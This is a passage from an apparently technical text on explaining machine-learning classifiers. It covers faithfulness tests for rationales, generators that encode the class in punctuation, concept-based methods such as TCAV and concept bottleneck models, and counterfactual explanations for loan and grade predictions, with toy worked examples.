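This requires a confidence for the toy classifier, which can be computed with the logistic function 1 / (1 + e^−(total − 3.5)). The confidence is above one half exactly when the output is "positive". The full review has a total of 8, so its confidence is 0.989.

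| Rationale | Confidence on rationale alone | Confidence without it | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| moving, funny | 0.622 | 0.622 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| great, moving | 0.924 | 0.182 | 0.065 | 0.807 |
| story | 0.029 | 0.989 | 0.960 | 0.000 |
| the whole review | 0.989 | 0.029 | 0.000 | 0.960 |

The tests correctly reject "story", which has no effect on the total. The word "great" and the pair "moving" and "funny" each score 0.367 on both measures. This tie is reasonable because both are valid rationales, but it means a designer can't use the scores to choose which one to show.

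The table also shows that longer rationales score better. "Great" and "moving" together beat "great" alone on both measures, although "moving" isn't needed for a positive output, and the whole review scores best. A fair comparison therefore has to use rationales of the same length. When a method gives every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues average the results for the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

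On film reviews, LIME had an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, simple gradients 0.142, attention 0.129 and random scores 0.058. The first three methods were close on sufficiency, between 0.093 and 0.112, against 0.330 for random scores. DeYoung and colleagues also measured agreement with the words that people had marked, and the three methods ranked in the opposite order, with attention best (0.417) and LIME worst (0.280). Someone who judged the methods by how sensible their highlights looked would have picked attention, even though removing its words affected the model least of the three.

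Both tests run the model on fragments of text that may look nothing like its training data, so some of the drop in confidence may be due to the unusual input. Another benchmark, ROAR, avoids this problem by retraining the model for each amount of deleted text, but the retrained model is not the one whose prediction needed explaining.

DeYoung and colleagues don't apply these tests to models that select words first, because they regard such rationales as faithful by construction. Some of their results show the limits of that guarantee. On a reading-comprehension dataset, one such model trained without human-marked evidence selected words that had no overlap with the evidence people had marked. Its answers still scored 0.648, barely below the 0.655 of a version trained with human-marked evidence. They attribute the mismatch to a breakdown in training.

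### A code made of punctuation

A predictor can do well on words that explain nothing, because the generator reads the full text and can work out the class, then signal it through its choice of words. *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a generator that selects a single comma from every negative text and a single full stop from every positive one. The predictor would be highly accurate. The rationale would also pass a sufficiency test and be faithful in a narrow sense, since the predictor did use the punctuation mark. But the generator would have made the real decision, from words that the user never sees.

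Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, describe a beer review with a positive rating for appearance, for which a trained model gave "." as its entire rationale. They chose the example for effect, but they also explain how punctuation can become a code for the rating even when the two are unrelated in the data.

Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative reviews all contain full stops, and an untrained generator happens to select a full stop in 60 of the positive reviews and 40 of the negative ones. The presence of a full stop doesn't indicate a review's class, but a *selected* full stop now comes from a positive review 60% of the time. The predictor learns this weak association. Selecting full stops in positive reviews then lowers the loss, so training strengthens the imbalance. In symbols, P(positive | full stop) equals P(positive), but P(positive | full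 stop, g) is higher, where g is the generator that made the selection.

Liu and colleagues trained a generator only to keep its selections short and connected, so it picked an essentially random 10% of each beer review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews was right only about 58% of the time on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. The first predictor was less accurate on new reviews, so memorisation may explain part of its 95%. The experiment is good evidence that a predictor can fit meaningless selections, but weaker evidence that generators often develop a code.

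Liu and colleagues' remedy is to add a third network, an attacker, trained to select words that make the predictor output the wrong class. If the predictor treats "." as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative review to make the predictor output "positive". The predictor is then trained to give both classes equal probability on whatever the attacker selects, which removes the association. Reviews with mixed opinions are harder to handle, because the attacker may select real criticism from a positive review. Liu and colleagues show that the predictor should still give genuine positive evidence a confidence of at least 0.75 if that evidence is at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones.

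F1 measures rationale quality by combining the share of selected words that annotators had marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. For the appearance of beers, with about 10% of the text selected, the attacker raised F1 from 48.8 to 57.8. For hotel service, F1 rose from 33.5 to 47.1 while accuracy went from 97.5% to 97.0%, so the poor rationales would not have been visible from accuracy alone. The exact size of the gains is uncertain because the text experiments used a single random seed and the lower hotel F1 score came from an earlier paper, but F1 improved over the basic model in all twelve text settings.

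### Good rationales for bad predictions

A model can also learn a misleading pattern in the data. Dai and Goebel imagine a radiology model whose rationale for a cancer diagnosis is the name of a hospital, much like the Vanderbilt tool that relied on where the confirmed cases came from. The rationale is good even though a doctor would reject the hospital's name as a reason for the diagnosis, because it accurately shows what the model used and lets the doctor see that the prediction shouldn't be relied on.

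The beer reviews contain a milder version of the problem. Ratings for different aspects of the same beer have an average correlation of 63.5%, so praise for the taste helps predict the rating for smell. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect in which the correlation was weaker. The high precision they achieved depends partly on this choice of data, and a hospital may not have enough patient records to be this selective.

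Researchers disagree about how to judge rationales given these problems. Dai and Goebel reject agreement with human annotations as an objective measure, because it would penalise a rationale that correctly identified the hospital name as the basis for the prediction. They prefer to measure accuracy with a limit on the number of selected words. Liu and colleagues use agreement with annotators instead of accuracy, because a model can predict accurately from a punctuation code. Both criticisms are right, and a code of full stops would still do well under Dai and Goebel's word limit.

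Dai and Goebel acknowledge that hidden codes remain possible, but argue that a small network is less likely to use one if it imitates a larger network. This helps only if someone has first checked the larger network for hidden codes, because the small network would copy any it uses.

The 58% test suggests that we can tell the two problems apart by giving the rationale to a separate predictor trained on full texts. If the hospital name really predicts cancer in the records, that predictor will probably respond to it too. But it won't respond to a full stop, because it never trained on the generator's selections.

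### Rationales that leave out half the evidence

A generator may also leave out relevant text. *Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual training objective, which favours the words that carry the most information about the correct class. Its example is a restaurant comment saying that the food is delicious and that the writer likes it very much. Once the model has either statement, the other adds little to its confidence, so the objective barely favours selecting both over selecting one.

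The toy classifier behaves the same way. Without its scoring words, the review has a confidence of 0.029. Adding "great" raises the confidence by 0.593, then adding "moving" raises it by 0.302, and finally adding "funny" raises it by only 0.065. Yet "moving" and "funny" add the same amount to the total.

Liu and colleagues tested this on real text by replacing some of the words that annotators had marked in beer reviews with random words from the same review. The prediction error fell quickly as the share of marked words they kept rose to about 60%, and slowly after that.

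Another method trains the generator on a different signal. The numbers in a network's last internal layer tend to form a long vector when the network receives input it has learned to use, and a short one when the input is unfamiliar or irrelevant. The generator selects the words that make this vector longest, while the predictor trains on the correct classes as before. Over five random seeds, F1 for the appearance of beers rose from 66.5 to 72.7 with the new objective, and to 75.2 when it was combined with the old one. For hotel cleanliness, the corresponding scores were 35.6, 39.8 and 40.4. The vector's length doesn't depend on the predicted class, though, so a long vector shows that the network can use the words but not which class they support.

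Whether a partial rationale is a fault depends on its purpose. "Great" is enough to support the toy prediction, so the rationale doesn't need the other words. But a refused customer such as CK wants to know which of her data counted against her, so her rationale needs to include all of them.

### Evidence for each class

Many reviews contain both praise and criticism, and a single rationale can mix the two. Chang and colleagues instead produce a separate rationale for each class, so every review gets one with the best evidence for "positive" and one with the best evidence for "negative", whichever class is correct.

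Training for the class "positive" involves three networks. A factual generator selects words from positive reviews. A counterfactual generator is trained to select words from negative reviews that look like selections from positive ones. A discriminator receives only the selected words and estimates which kind of review they came from. Training rewards the factual generator for helping the discriminator and the counterfactual generator for misleading it. Another three networks do the same for "negative", although in practice the networks share many of their weights.

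This contest discourages punctuation codes. If the factual generator selected full stops, the counterfactual generator could do the same, because negative reviews contain full stops too, and the discriminator couldn't use them to tell the two generators apart. The factual generator does better by selecting words that are common in positive reviews and rare in negative ones. For example, if "superb" appears in 30% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the counterfactual generator can select it in at most 5% of its reviews. Chang and colleagues prove that the contest favours such words in a simplified setting where word order doesn't matter and words occur independently of each other, neither of which is true of real reviews.

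On Amazon book reviews, with about a fifth of the text selected, the factual rationales had an F1 of 43.6, compared with 29.5 for the design of Lei and colleagues. For the smell of beers, they scored lower than that design, at 40.1 compared with 57.3, possibly because the marked passages often contain mixed opinions.

The counterfactual rationales were less complete. On the book reviews, the annotations marked 72.2% of their words as evidence for the opposite class, but the rationales covered only 20.2% of that evidence. Some were also about the wrong topic. In one review that rated a beer's appearance positively, the method chose "really light body like water" as evidence for a negative rating, although the reviewer was describing how the beer felt in the mouth. Workers who read only the counterfactual rationales for hotel cleanliness guessed the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, as intended,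 but often because the words were about another aspect of the hotel.

A counterfactual rationale is a selection of words from the original text that support a class other than the correct one. Despite its name, it is not a counterfactual change. Suppose the toy review read "A great story, moving and often funny, but dull", which has a total of 3 and is correctly labelled "negative". The counterfactual rationale would be "great", perhaps with "moving" and "funny", which support "positive". The smallest deletion that makes the output positive removes "dull", which isn't part of that rationale. Together, the two rationales help answer the contrastive question of why the review is negative rather than positive by showing the evidence for each class, but neither shows what to edit.

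### What a rationale leaves open

A rationale also reveals little about how the network treats a class in general. The word "dull" has the largest weight in the classifier, but no rationale for the original toy review could include it because the review doesn't contain it. Collecting rationales from thousands of reviews would reveal more of the important words. But a generator that stops early would still omit the same kind of evidence each time, and in a real network a word such as "funny" may count toward a positive prediction in one sentence and against it in the next.

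A rationale also doesn't show what change to the input would alter the prediction. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence the model loses when the rationale is removed, not whether the predicted class changes. DeYoung and colleagues mention an alternative from earlier research, which counts how many important words someone must erase before the prediction flips. "Great" is a rationale for both the short review "A great story" and the full toy review, but deleting it changes the prediction only for the short one.

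## How can one list what a network associates with a class?

Collecting rationales, even thousands of them, is a poor way to list what a network associates with a class. "Superb acting" in one film review and "a brilliant lead performance" in another support the same class for the same reason, but a count of rationale words treats them as unrelated. Photographs are harder still, because a patch of pixels in one zebra picture has no counterpart in the next. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) adds that highlighted pixels show where the important part of an image is, but not what it is. If the highlight covers a zebra's flank, the stripes, the colour or the animal's outline may have mattered. A list of class concepts therefore needs a way to group similar evidence from many inputs and to measure how much each group matters to the class.

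### Keywords and concepts for a news class

A text classifier can group the evidence while it learns to classify. *Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes such a network, called an abstraction-aggregation network, which was used to sort news articles into business, entertainment, sports, health and technology.

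A pretrained language network first turns each word t into a vector hₜ that depends on the surrounding words. Ten concept units then weight the words. Unit k has a learned vector gₖ, and the weight it gives to word t is

αₖₜ = exp(gₖ · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(gₖ · hₛ)

where s runs over all the words in the article. The weights are largest for words whose vectors resemble gₖ, so each unit works like a cluster. The unit averages the word vectors using these weights. A second layer gives each unit a weight βₖ, and the classifier receives the weighted sum of the ten averages.

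Training uses only the class labels, so nothing forces the units to represent sensible themes. Shi and colleagues therefore add a penalty when different units weight the same words, and randomly drop a small share of the βₖ during training. Without the random dropping, a single unit had 82% of the weight for sports, and the units' keywords no longer formed coherent themes.

A concept's score for a class is proportional to its average βₖ over the training articles that the network put in that class. A keyword's score is the sum of its αₖₜ over the same articles, divided by a figure based on how often the word occurs in the whole training set. This division keeps words like "the" off the list. The results for business were as follows.

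| Concept | Score for "business" | Leading keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 0.173 | inc, corp, massachusetts, boston |
| General business terms | 0.168 | economy, retailer, company, startup |
| Economy and finance (a) | 0.151 | biotechnology, banking, tech, startup |
| Economy and finance (b) | 0.124 | economic, health, banking, finance |
| Economy and finance (c) | 0.107 | financial, economic, banking, auto |
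| Locations | 0.086 | boston, massachusetts, cambridge, washington |
| Occupations | 0.054 | economist, executive, spokesman, analyst |

The names in the left column come from people who read the keywords. The other three units collected mostly punctuation and fragments of words.

The list also revealed a fault in the data. "Boston" and "Massachusetts" rank high because many of the business articles came from *The Boston Globe*. This is the same kind of problem as the hospital in the Vanderbilt records, and a developer could find it from the list without reading any articles.

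To check that the keywords matter, Shi and colleagues built a much simpler classifier. It takes the five words with the highest attention weights in an article and multiplies their keyword scores for each class. Its output matched the network's on 84% of news articles. The network was wrong on 20% of the articles where the two disagreed and on only 6% of those where they agreed, so a disagreement can warn that the network may be wrong.

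The match shows that the keywords predict the network's output, but they could do so even if the network relied on something else. Shi and colleagues call the links between keywords and predictions causal, which their evidence doesn't establish. The scores come from attention weights, which did worse than LIME in DeYoung and colleagues' comprehensiveness test. A stronger test would be to delete a concept's keywords from the articles and run the network again.

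### Testing a concept that the user chooses

Shi and colleagues' units represent whatever themes come out of training, but an auditor may want to know about a particular theme, such as gender. Kim and colleagues' method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), works for any concept the user can illustrate with examples, even if it is not one of the network's labels.

The user chooses a hidden layer and collects examples of the concept and some random inputs. In one test, 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine were enough. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the layer's activations for the examples from those for the random inputs. The concept activation vector v is perpendicular to the boundary between the two groups and points towards the examples.

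Let f(x) be the layer's activations for input x, and let h be the function that the rest of the network uses to turn activations into the score for one class. The sensitivity of that score to the concept is

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move towards the concept. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which the rate is positive:

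TCAV = (number of inputs in the class with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in the class)

For an additive model like the toy film classifier, S(x) would be the same for every review, so the TCAV score could only be 0 or 1. Networks are not additive, and S(x) varies from input to input. Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the zebra score is 5a₁ − a₂². Striped pictures have average activations of (4, 5), and random pictures (1, 1). Subtracting the random average from the striped one, a simple substitute for training a classifier, gives (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when scaled to length 1. The gradient of the zebra score is (5, −2a₂), so S(x) = 3 − 1.6a₂. The table shows S(x) for four zebra pictures, calculated with this vector and with a slightly different one.

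| Zebra picture | a₂ | S(x) with v = (0.6, 0.8) | S(x) with v = (0.65, 0.76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.0 | 3.25 |
| B | 1 | 1.4 | 1.73 |
| C | 2 | −0.2 | 0.21 |
| D | 4 | −3.4 | −2.83 |
| TCAV score | | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Only the sign of the sensitivity counts, so pictures A and B contribute equally even though the zebra score is more than twice as sensitive in A. Kim and colleagues mention that a different measure could take the size into account.

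The researchers tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could verify independently. They printed captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of misleading captions. If a network still did well on pictures without captions, it must have been using the picture. TCAV scores closely matched performance on this test for cabs and cucumbers. Fifty people also judged two of the networks from saliency maps, which mark the important pixels. They identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

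The method also found associations that nobody had deliberately built in. In widely used image networks, the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron". In a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4, aneurysms that doctors associate with level 2 had a fairly high score for level 1. Consistent with this, the model often graded level 1 patients as level 2. The doctor who advised the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less importance at level 1.

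### Why repeated runs disagree

The last column of the table shows what can happen when the user draws new random pictures. The vector turns slightly, the sign for picture C changes, and the score rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that real users may get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another. Since 0.5 means no consistent effect, the two runs lead to different conclusions.

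Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models agreed, but the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute this to inputs with a sensitivity at or near zero. If an input's sensitivity approaches zero as the vector becomes more precise, even a tiny remaining error determines its sign, so the input still counts either fully or not at all towards the score.

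Their remedy is to average several runs. If s independent runs each have variance σ², their average has variance σ²/s. A user with 2,000 random pictures should therefore divide them among many runs instead of using them all in one. Someone who needs the vector itself, for example to steer a model's output, should instead use as many pictures per run as possible. They recommend computing the vector by subtracting averages, as in the example above, which is about 46 times faster than fitting a logistic regression.

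Kim and colleagues had already recommended repeated runs, typically 500, and kept a concept only if its scores differed significantly from 0.5. This test correctly removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras in one layer. But averaging only reduces the error from random sampling. If the vector represents something other than the concept on its label, every run will have the same error.

### What a concept vector really represents

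Nicolson and colleagues demonstrate such a mistake with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes. One class was "striped triangles", so colour was irrelevant. When every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high scores across several layers. When the researchers changed the data so that triangles were the only red shapes, "red" got a high score too. The network trained on the changed data classified all 2,374 test pictures containing striped triangles correctly, so it probably wasn't using red. Because the red examples were all triangles, the "red" vector had partly become a "triangle" vector.

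An auditor could make the same error with "female" and "apron". If most of the pictures illustrating "female" show kitchens, a high score might reflect the kitchens. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts before interpreting any score, since vectors that point in nearly the same direction can't separate the concepts.

The result can also depend on which layer is tested. For the class "solid red squares", "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although both layers encoded the shape well. Most combinations of concept and class were more consistent, but in 14% of those tested on a standard photograph network and 23% on the artificial pictures, no more than three quarters of the layers agreed on the direction of the effect. A user who tests only one layer cannot detect such disagreement, so Nicolson and colleagues advise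 testing several.

The negative examples also help define the concept. The researchers trained a network to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, and tried to learn vectors for features that dermatologists look for. With random pictures as the negative examples, the linear classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time, where 50% is chance. Using pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature gave better vectors. But these vectors have a different meaning, because they separate the feature from its absence rather than from skin pictures in general.

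### The dataset behind the concepts

Users often take concept examples from a ready-made collection of labelled images, called a probe dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained the same scene classifier with two such collections, ADE20k and Pascal, and got very different lists. In one method, they fitted a logistic regression to predict the classifier's output from the objects in each picture. These were the most important objects for three classes.

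| Scene | With ADE20k | With Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

Both columns describe the same classifier, so the differences come from the probe data. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures, which may be why "dog" appears in the Pascal list for corn field. A developer who read that list might search the training data for dogs.

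Concept activation vectors were also unstable. For 32 concepts that both datasets illustrated well, the vectors from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The comparison didn't cover TCAV scores, so it doesn't show how many conclusions about a class would change. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data, but they acknowledge that few large labelled collections exist.

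They also question whether networks recognise the listed concepts at all. One method explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door. When the researchers trained simple classifiers on a network's features, all five objects were harder to recognise than a bathroom. On a recognition scale of 0 to 100, the bathroom scored 43.3, the toilet 39.9 and the screen door 9.6. A network is unlikely to identify a bathroom by first finding a screen door that it can barely detect. The toilet is a less convincing example, since the network could still use the toilets that are easy to see.

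### Finding concepts without labelled examples

These tests cover only concepts that someone thought of in advance. The hospital in the Vanderbilt records would have gone unnoticed if nobody had suspected it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes ACE, a method that avoids this limitation for images. ACE cuts pictures of one class into segments of several sizes and groups the segments into clusters. Each cluster provides the examples for one concept, which the user can test with TCAV. Someone still has to look at the segments and name the concept, and it might be unclear whether a cluster represents wheels or just dark round things.

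Another approach factorises the activations. A program puts the activations for many pieces of input in the rows of a matrix A, then looks for two smaller matrices with A ≈ UV. Each row of V is a concept direction, and U records how much of each concept every piece contains. CRAFT does this for image crops and requires all entries to be zero or positive, so concepts can add to each other but not cancel out. With text, grouping activations similarly yields clusters of words in context, which can separate "funny" meaning amusing from "funny" meaning odd.

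For language models, researchers now often use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations a from a much longer list of numbers z, most of which must be zero. In a simple version, training minimises

‖a − Dz‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

where the columns of D are directions in the layer and the λ term charges for every active number. Each direction is called a feature, and people or another model name it by reading the texts in which it is most active. To build a class list, one could compare how active each feature is in articles that the model labels "business" and in other articles. This comparison finds associations. To learn whether the model uses a feature, one has to remove it from the activations and measure the change in the class score. The rebuilt activations are also never exact, so a part of what the model uses may be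 missing from every feature.

Lee and colleagues describe the same problem with probing. A probe may read a property from a layer's activations even though the network doesn't use that property. TCAV goes further by measuring a concept's effect on the class score, but as in the red triangle example, the measured effect may come from a different concept.

### Is the list complete?

A long list may still omit what matters most. Yeh and colleagues point out that a TCAV score shows only that a concept is related to a prediction, so a user might find several mildly relevant concepts and miss the decisive one. To detect this, they measure how well the concepts alone reproduce the network's accuracy. The program records how strongly each part of an input matches each concept vector, and a second network tries to rebuild the activations from these numbers. The rest of the original network then classifies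 the result, and

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the network − chance)

If a network with two equally common classes is right 90% of the time and the concepts alone give 70% accuracy, completeness is (70 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 0.5. In the odd-or-even model from the first section, completeness is 1 with every feature on the list and drops to 0 if any one is missing, so the score doesn't measure what share of the concepts someone has found. A high score also doesn't prove that the concepts are meaningful, because even random directions allow a perfect reconstruction if there are as many independent ones as the layer has activations.

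Another method described by Yeh and colleagues produces a weighted list directly. In the last hidden layer, the score for a class is a weighted sum of activations, and the method approximates the vector of weights w by concept vectors:

w ≈ α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + αₘcₘ

with every α zero or positive and only a few above zero. The restriction to positive weights makes the list easier to read, but it leaves out concepts that count against the class. For the class "positive" in the toy film classifier, "dull" would be missing.

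### Predicting the concepts first

A designer who can build a new network can make the concepts part of the prediction. In a concept bottleneck model, one layer has a unit for each named concept, such as the wing colour of a bird, and the final classifier receives only these units' values. If that classifier is linear, its weights for a class give the list of concepts associated with it, so nobody needs to search for concept vectors after training.

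This requires training data with concept labels as well as class labels. Lee and colleagues describe several ways to avoid labelling the concepts. A designer can take candidate concepts from a knowledge base, a list of 20,000 common English words or a language model such as GPT-3. CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, then measures how well each concept matches each picture.

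The guarantee is weaker than it looks, because a unit's value can carry more information than its name suggests. Suppose a film-review model has a unit for "praises the acting". It might output 0.95 for reviews that praise the acting and contain no complaints, and 0.90 for reviews that praise the acting but call the plot dull. Both values mean "yes" to a reader, but the final classifier can use the difference to predict the class. Researchers call this leakage, and it resembles the punctuation codes from the previous section. Accuracy stays high, but the list of weights attributes information about the plot to "praises the acting".

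Rounding each unit to 0 or 1 before the final classifier removes these small differences. If the named concepts are not enough for the task, accuracy will then fall, which reveals the shortage. A designer can also add a few unnamed units for the remaining information and report how much of the prediction depends on them. Neither repair ensures that a unit responds to the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier research in which concept bottleneck models sometimes predicted a concept from parts of the picture far from the object. If the network infers "wing colour" from the background, listing that concept is misleading even after rounding.

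### How long can the list be?

People also have to read these lists, which in common methods range from 112 concepts, in a bottleneck model for birds, to more than 1,000. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people recruited online to mark which concepts were present in a picture and then choose which of four classes the model had predicted. Some participants saw ten example pictures for each class instead of concepts.

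| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per picture | Correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

The figures for the correct class in the first three rows assume that participants chose the highest-scoring class, given the concepts they had marked. Longer lists took more time and led to more missed concepts, and they did not help participants identify the class. The advantage over example pictures was small compared with the variation between participants.

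When asked to weigh simplicity against correctness, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that 32 is the upper limit. This limit is based on what participants said they preferred, since nobody had to work with more than 32 concepts, and most participants knew little about machine learning. The researchers note that a developer looking for a fault may accept a longer list.

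### A typical concept may have played no part

Even a short, stable and faithful list describes the class rather than any single case. Shi and colleagues' network makes this difference easy to see because it gives each concept's weight both for a single article and for the whole business class. The article in this table was a business story whose most important keyword was "boston".

| Concept | Score for "business" | Weight in this article |
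|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 0.173 | 0.180 |
| Occupations | 0.054 | 0.122 |
| Locations | 0.086 | 0.116 |
| Economy and finance (c) | 0.107 | 0.047 |

In this prediction, one of the finance concepts had less than half its usual weight, and occupations had more than twice their usual weight. The only keyword for locations was "boston", the word that exposed the bias in the data. A unit that had picked out almost nothing but special characters had a weight of 0.103, more than double that of the finance concept. An editor who used the class list to explain this prediction would overstate the role of finance and miss the special characters.

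TCAV can mislead in the same way. Stripes raise the zebra score for pictures A and B in the earlier example but lower it for picture D, and a single score for the class doesn't show this. S(x) is available for each picture, but it measures how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly towards "striped", so it can be positive for a picture with no visible stripes. A doctor can use the high score for aneurysms at level 1 of the eye-disease model to learn what to be suspicious of, but she can't use it to tell whether her patient has any, or whether the grade would have been different without them.

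## How is the smallest change that alters a prediction found?

To learn whether a patient's grade for eye disease depended on the aneurysms in a scan, a doctor could have someone edit them out of the picture and then run the model again. If the grade changes, the edit is a counterfactual change, though a smaller edit might have been enough. Finding the smallest one is an optimisation problem. For a model f and an input x, a program looks for the new input x′ that solves

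minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x)

where d is the distance between the two inputs. If the user asks about a particular class y′, the condition becomes f(x′) = y′. The model determines which inputs satisfy the condition, but someone has to choose d.

### Four smallest changes for one loan

Suppose a bank approves a loan if income + 2 × savings is at least 60, with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant with an income of 40 and savings of 5 scores 50, so the bank refuses. An extra 10 in income or 5 in savings would have been enough for approval.

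In pounds, the change in savings is smaller. But if incomes typically differ by 10 between applicants and savings by 2.5, then adding 5 to savings is more unusual than adding 10 to income. Dividing each change by its typical spread gives 10/10 = 1 for income and 5/2.5 = 2 for savings, so the change in income is smaller by this measure.

The applicant could also change both amounts. The best combination depends on whether distance is measured as the sum of the changes or as the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

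| Distance | Smallest change | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, in thousands | savings +5 | 5 |
| Straight line, in thousands | income +2, savings +4 | 4.47 |
| Sum, each change divided by its spread | income +10 | 1 |
| Straight line, each change divided by its spread | income +8, savings +1 | 0.89 |

All four changes bring the score to exactly 60. The bank's rule and the applicant's data are the same in every row, so the choice of distance determines which change is given as the explanation.

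### Adjusting the input instead of the weights

When researchers train a network, they hold the data fixed and adjust the weights. Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual by holding the weights fixed and adjusting the input. They minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f(x′) is now the model's score and y′ is the score the user wants. The number λ sets how much a missed target costs. The program solves the problem repeatedly with larger values of λ until the score is close enough to the target.

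In the loan example, with the sum in thousands as the distance, λ = 0.1 gives 3.75 thousand more in savings and a score of 57.5. The score rises to 59.75 with λ = 1 and 59.975 with λ = 10. It never reaches 60, so the bank would have to round its advice up to 5 thousand.

With a real network, the program follows the gradient of this cost with respect to the input. It may stop at a change that is smaller than similar alternatives but not the smallest overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random inputs and keep the best result. *CFNOW*, a method described in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), first finds any change that alters the class and then improves it. In the loan example, it might add 10 to both income and savings, which gives a score of 80, and then undo any part of those increases that isn't needed.

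Wachter and colleagues show how much the distance matters using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to be different about a student for the network to give an average prediction. One white student with a low predicted grade had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3.

| Distance | Grade average needed | Exam score needed |
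|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Sum of differences, adjusted for spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible on the usual American scale, which ends at about 4. Wachter and colleagues suggest starting with the distance in the last row because minimizing it tends to change few features. They measure a feature's spread by its median absolute deviation, which is how far its values typically lie from their median. A few extreme values barely affect this measure.

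The search also returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −0.4, where the data used 0 for white and 1 for black. The researchers therefore ran it once with race fixed at each value and kept the result closer to the original input. For both black students in their examples, that result changed the student's race to white as well as the exam score, so the predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for white students didn't change race, but this doesn't prove that race had no effect on their predictions, because a smallest change includes only some of the features that matter. An auditor has to vary race directly to test for an effect.

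### Why offer counterfactuals to the people affected?

Wachter and colleagues say an explanation could help an affected person understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change for a better result under the current model. In their view, none of these requires explaining the model's internal workings, which would be hard to convey to a layperson. A statement about income is short and reveals little about the company's algorithm.

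They wanted companies to offer counterfactuals after every automated decision, favourable or not. At the time, they said the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled in CK's case that it does.

A counterfactual can also expose a mistake in the data. An applicant who learns that an income of 50 would have been enough may realise that she already earns 50 and that the bank recorded the wrong figure. If the bank had mentioned only savings, she would have had no reason to check her income.

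Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, add that a counterfactual is always true of the model, because it gives the model's actual output for the altered input, whereas LIME relies on an approximation. This is an advantage, but an applicant who receives only one of the four changes in the loan table won't learn about the other three.

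### Changing words instead of numbers

A program can raise an income by one pound at a time, but it can't turn "great" into "dull" in small steps. A gradient can suggest which word to replace, but following it usually leads to numbers that don't correspond to any word. Trying every replacement is impossible, because with a vocabulary of 30,000 words there are more than nine trillion ways to replace two words in a 145-word review. The edited review also has to read like normal text, or the prediction may change just because the input is garbled.

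In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2021) use a second network, the editor, to propose new words. The editor is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in text, trained further on texts with class labels. For each text, they use gradients to find the words that most influence the classifier's score for that label. They mask those words, between 20% and 55% of the text, and train the editor to restore them from the label and the remaining text.

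To explain a new prediction, MiCE again masks the most influential words, but gives the editor the label of the *target* class. If "great" is masked in the toy film review and the label is "negative", the editor might fill the gap with "dull". MiCE generates 15 versions for each mask and runs the classifier on them.

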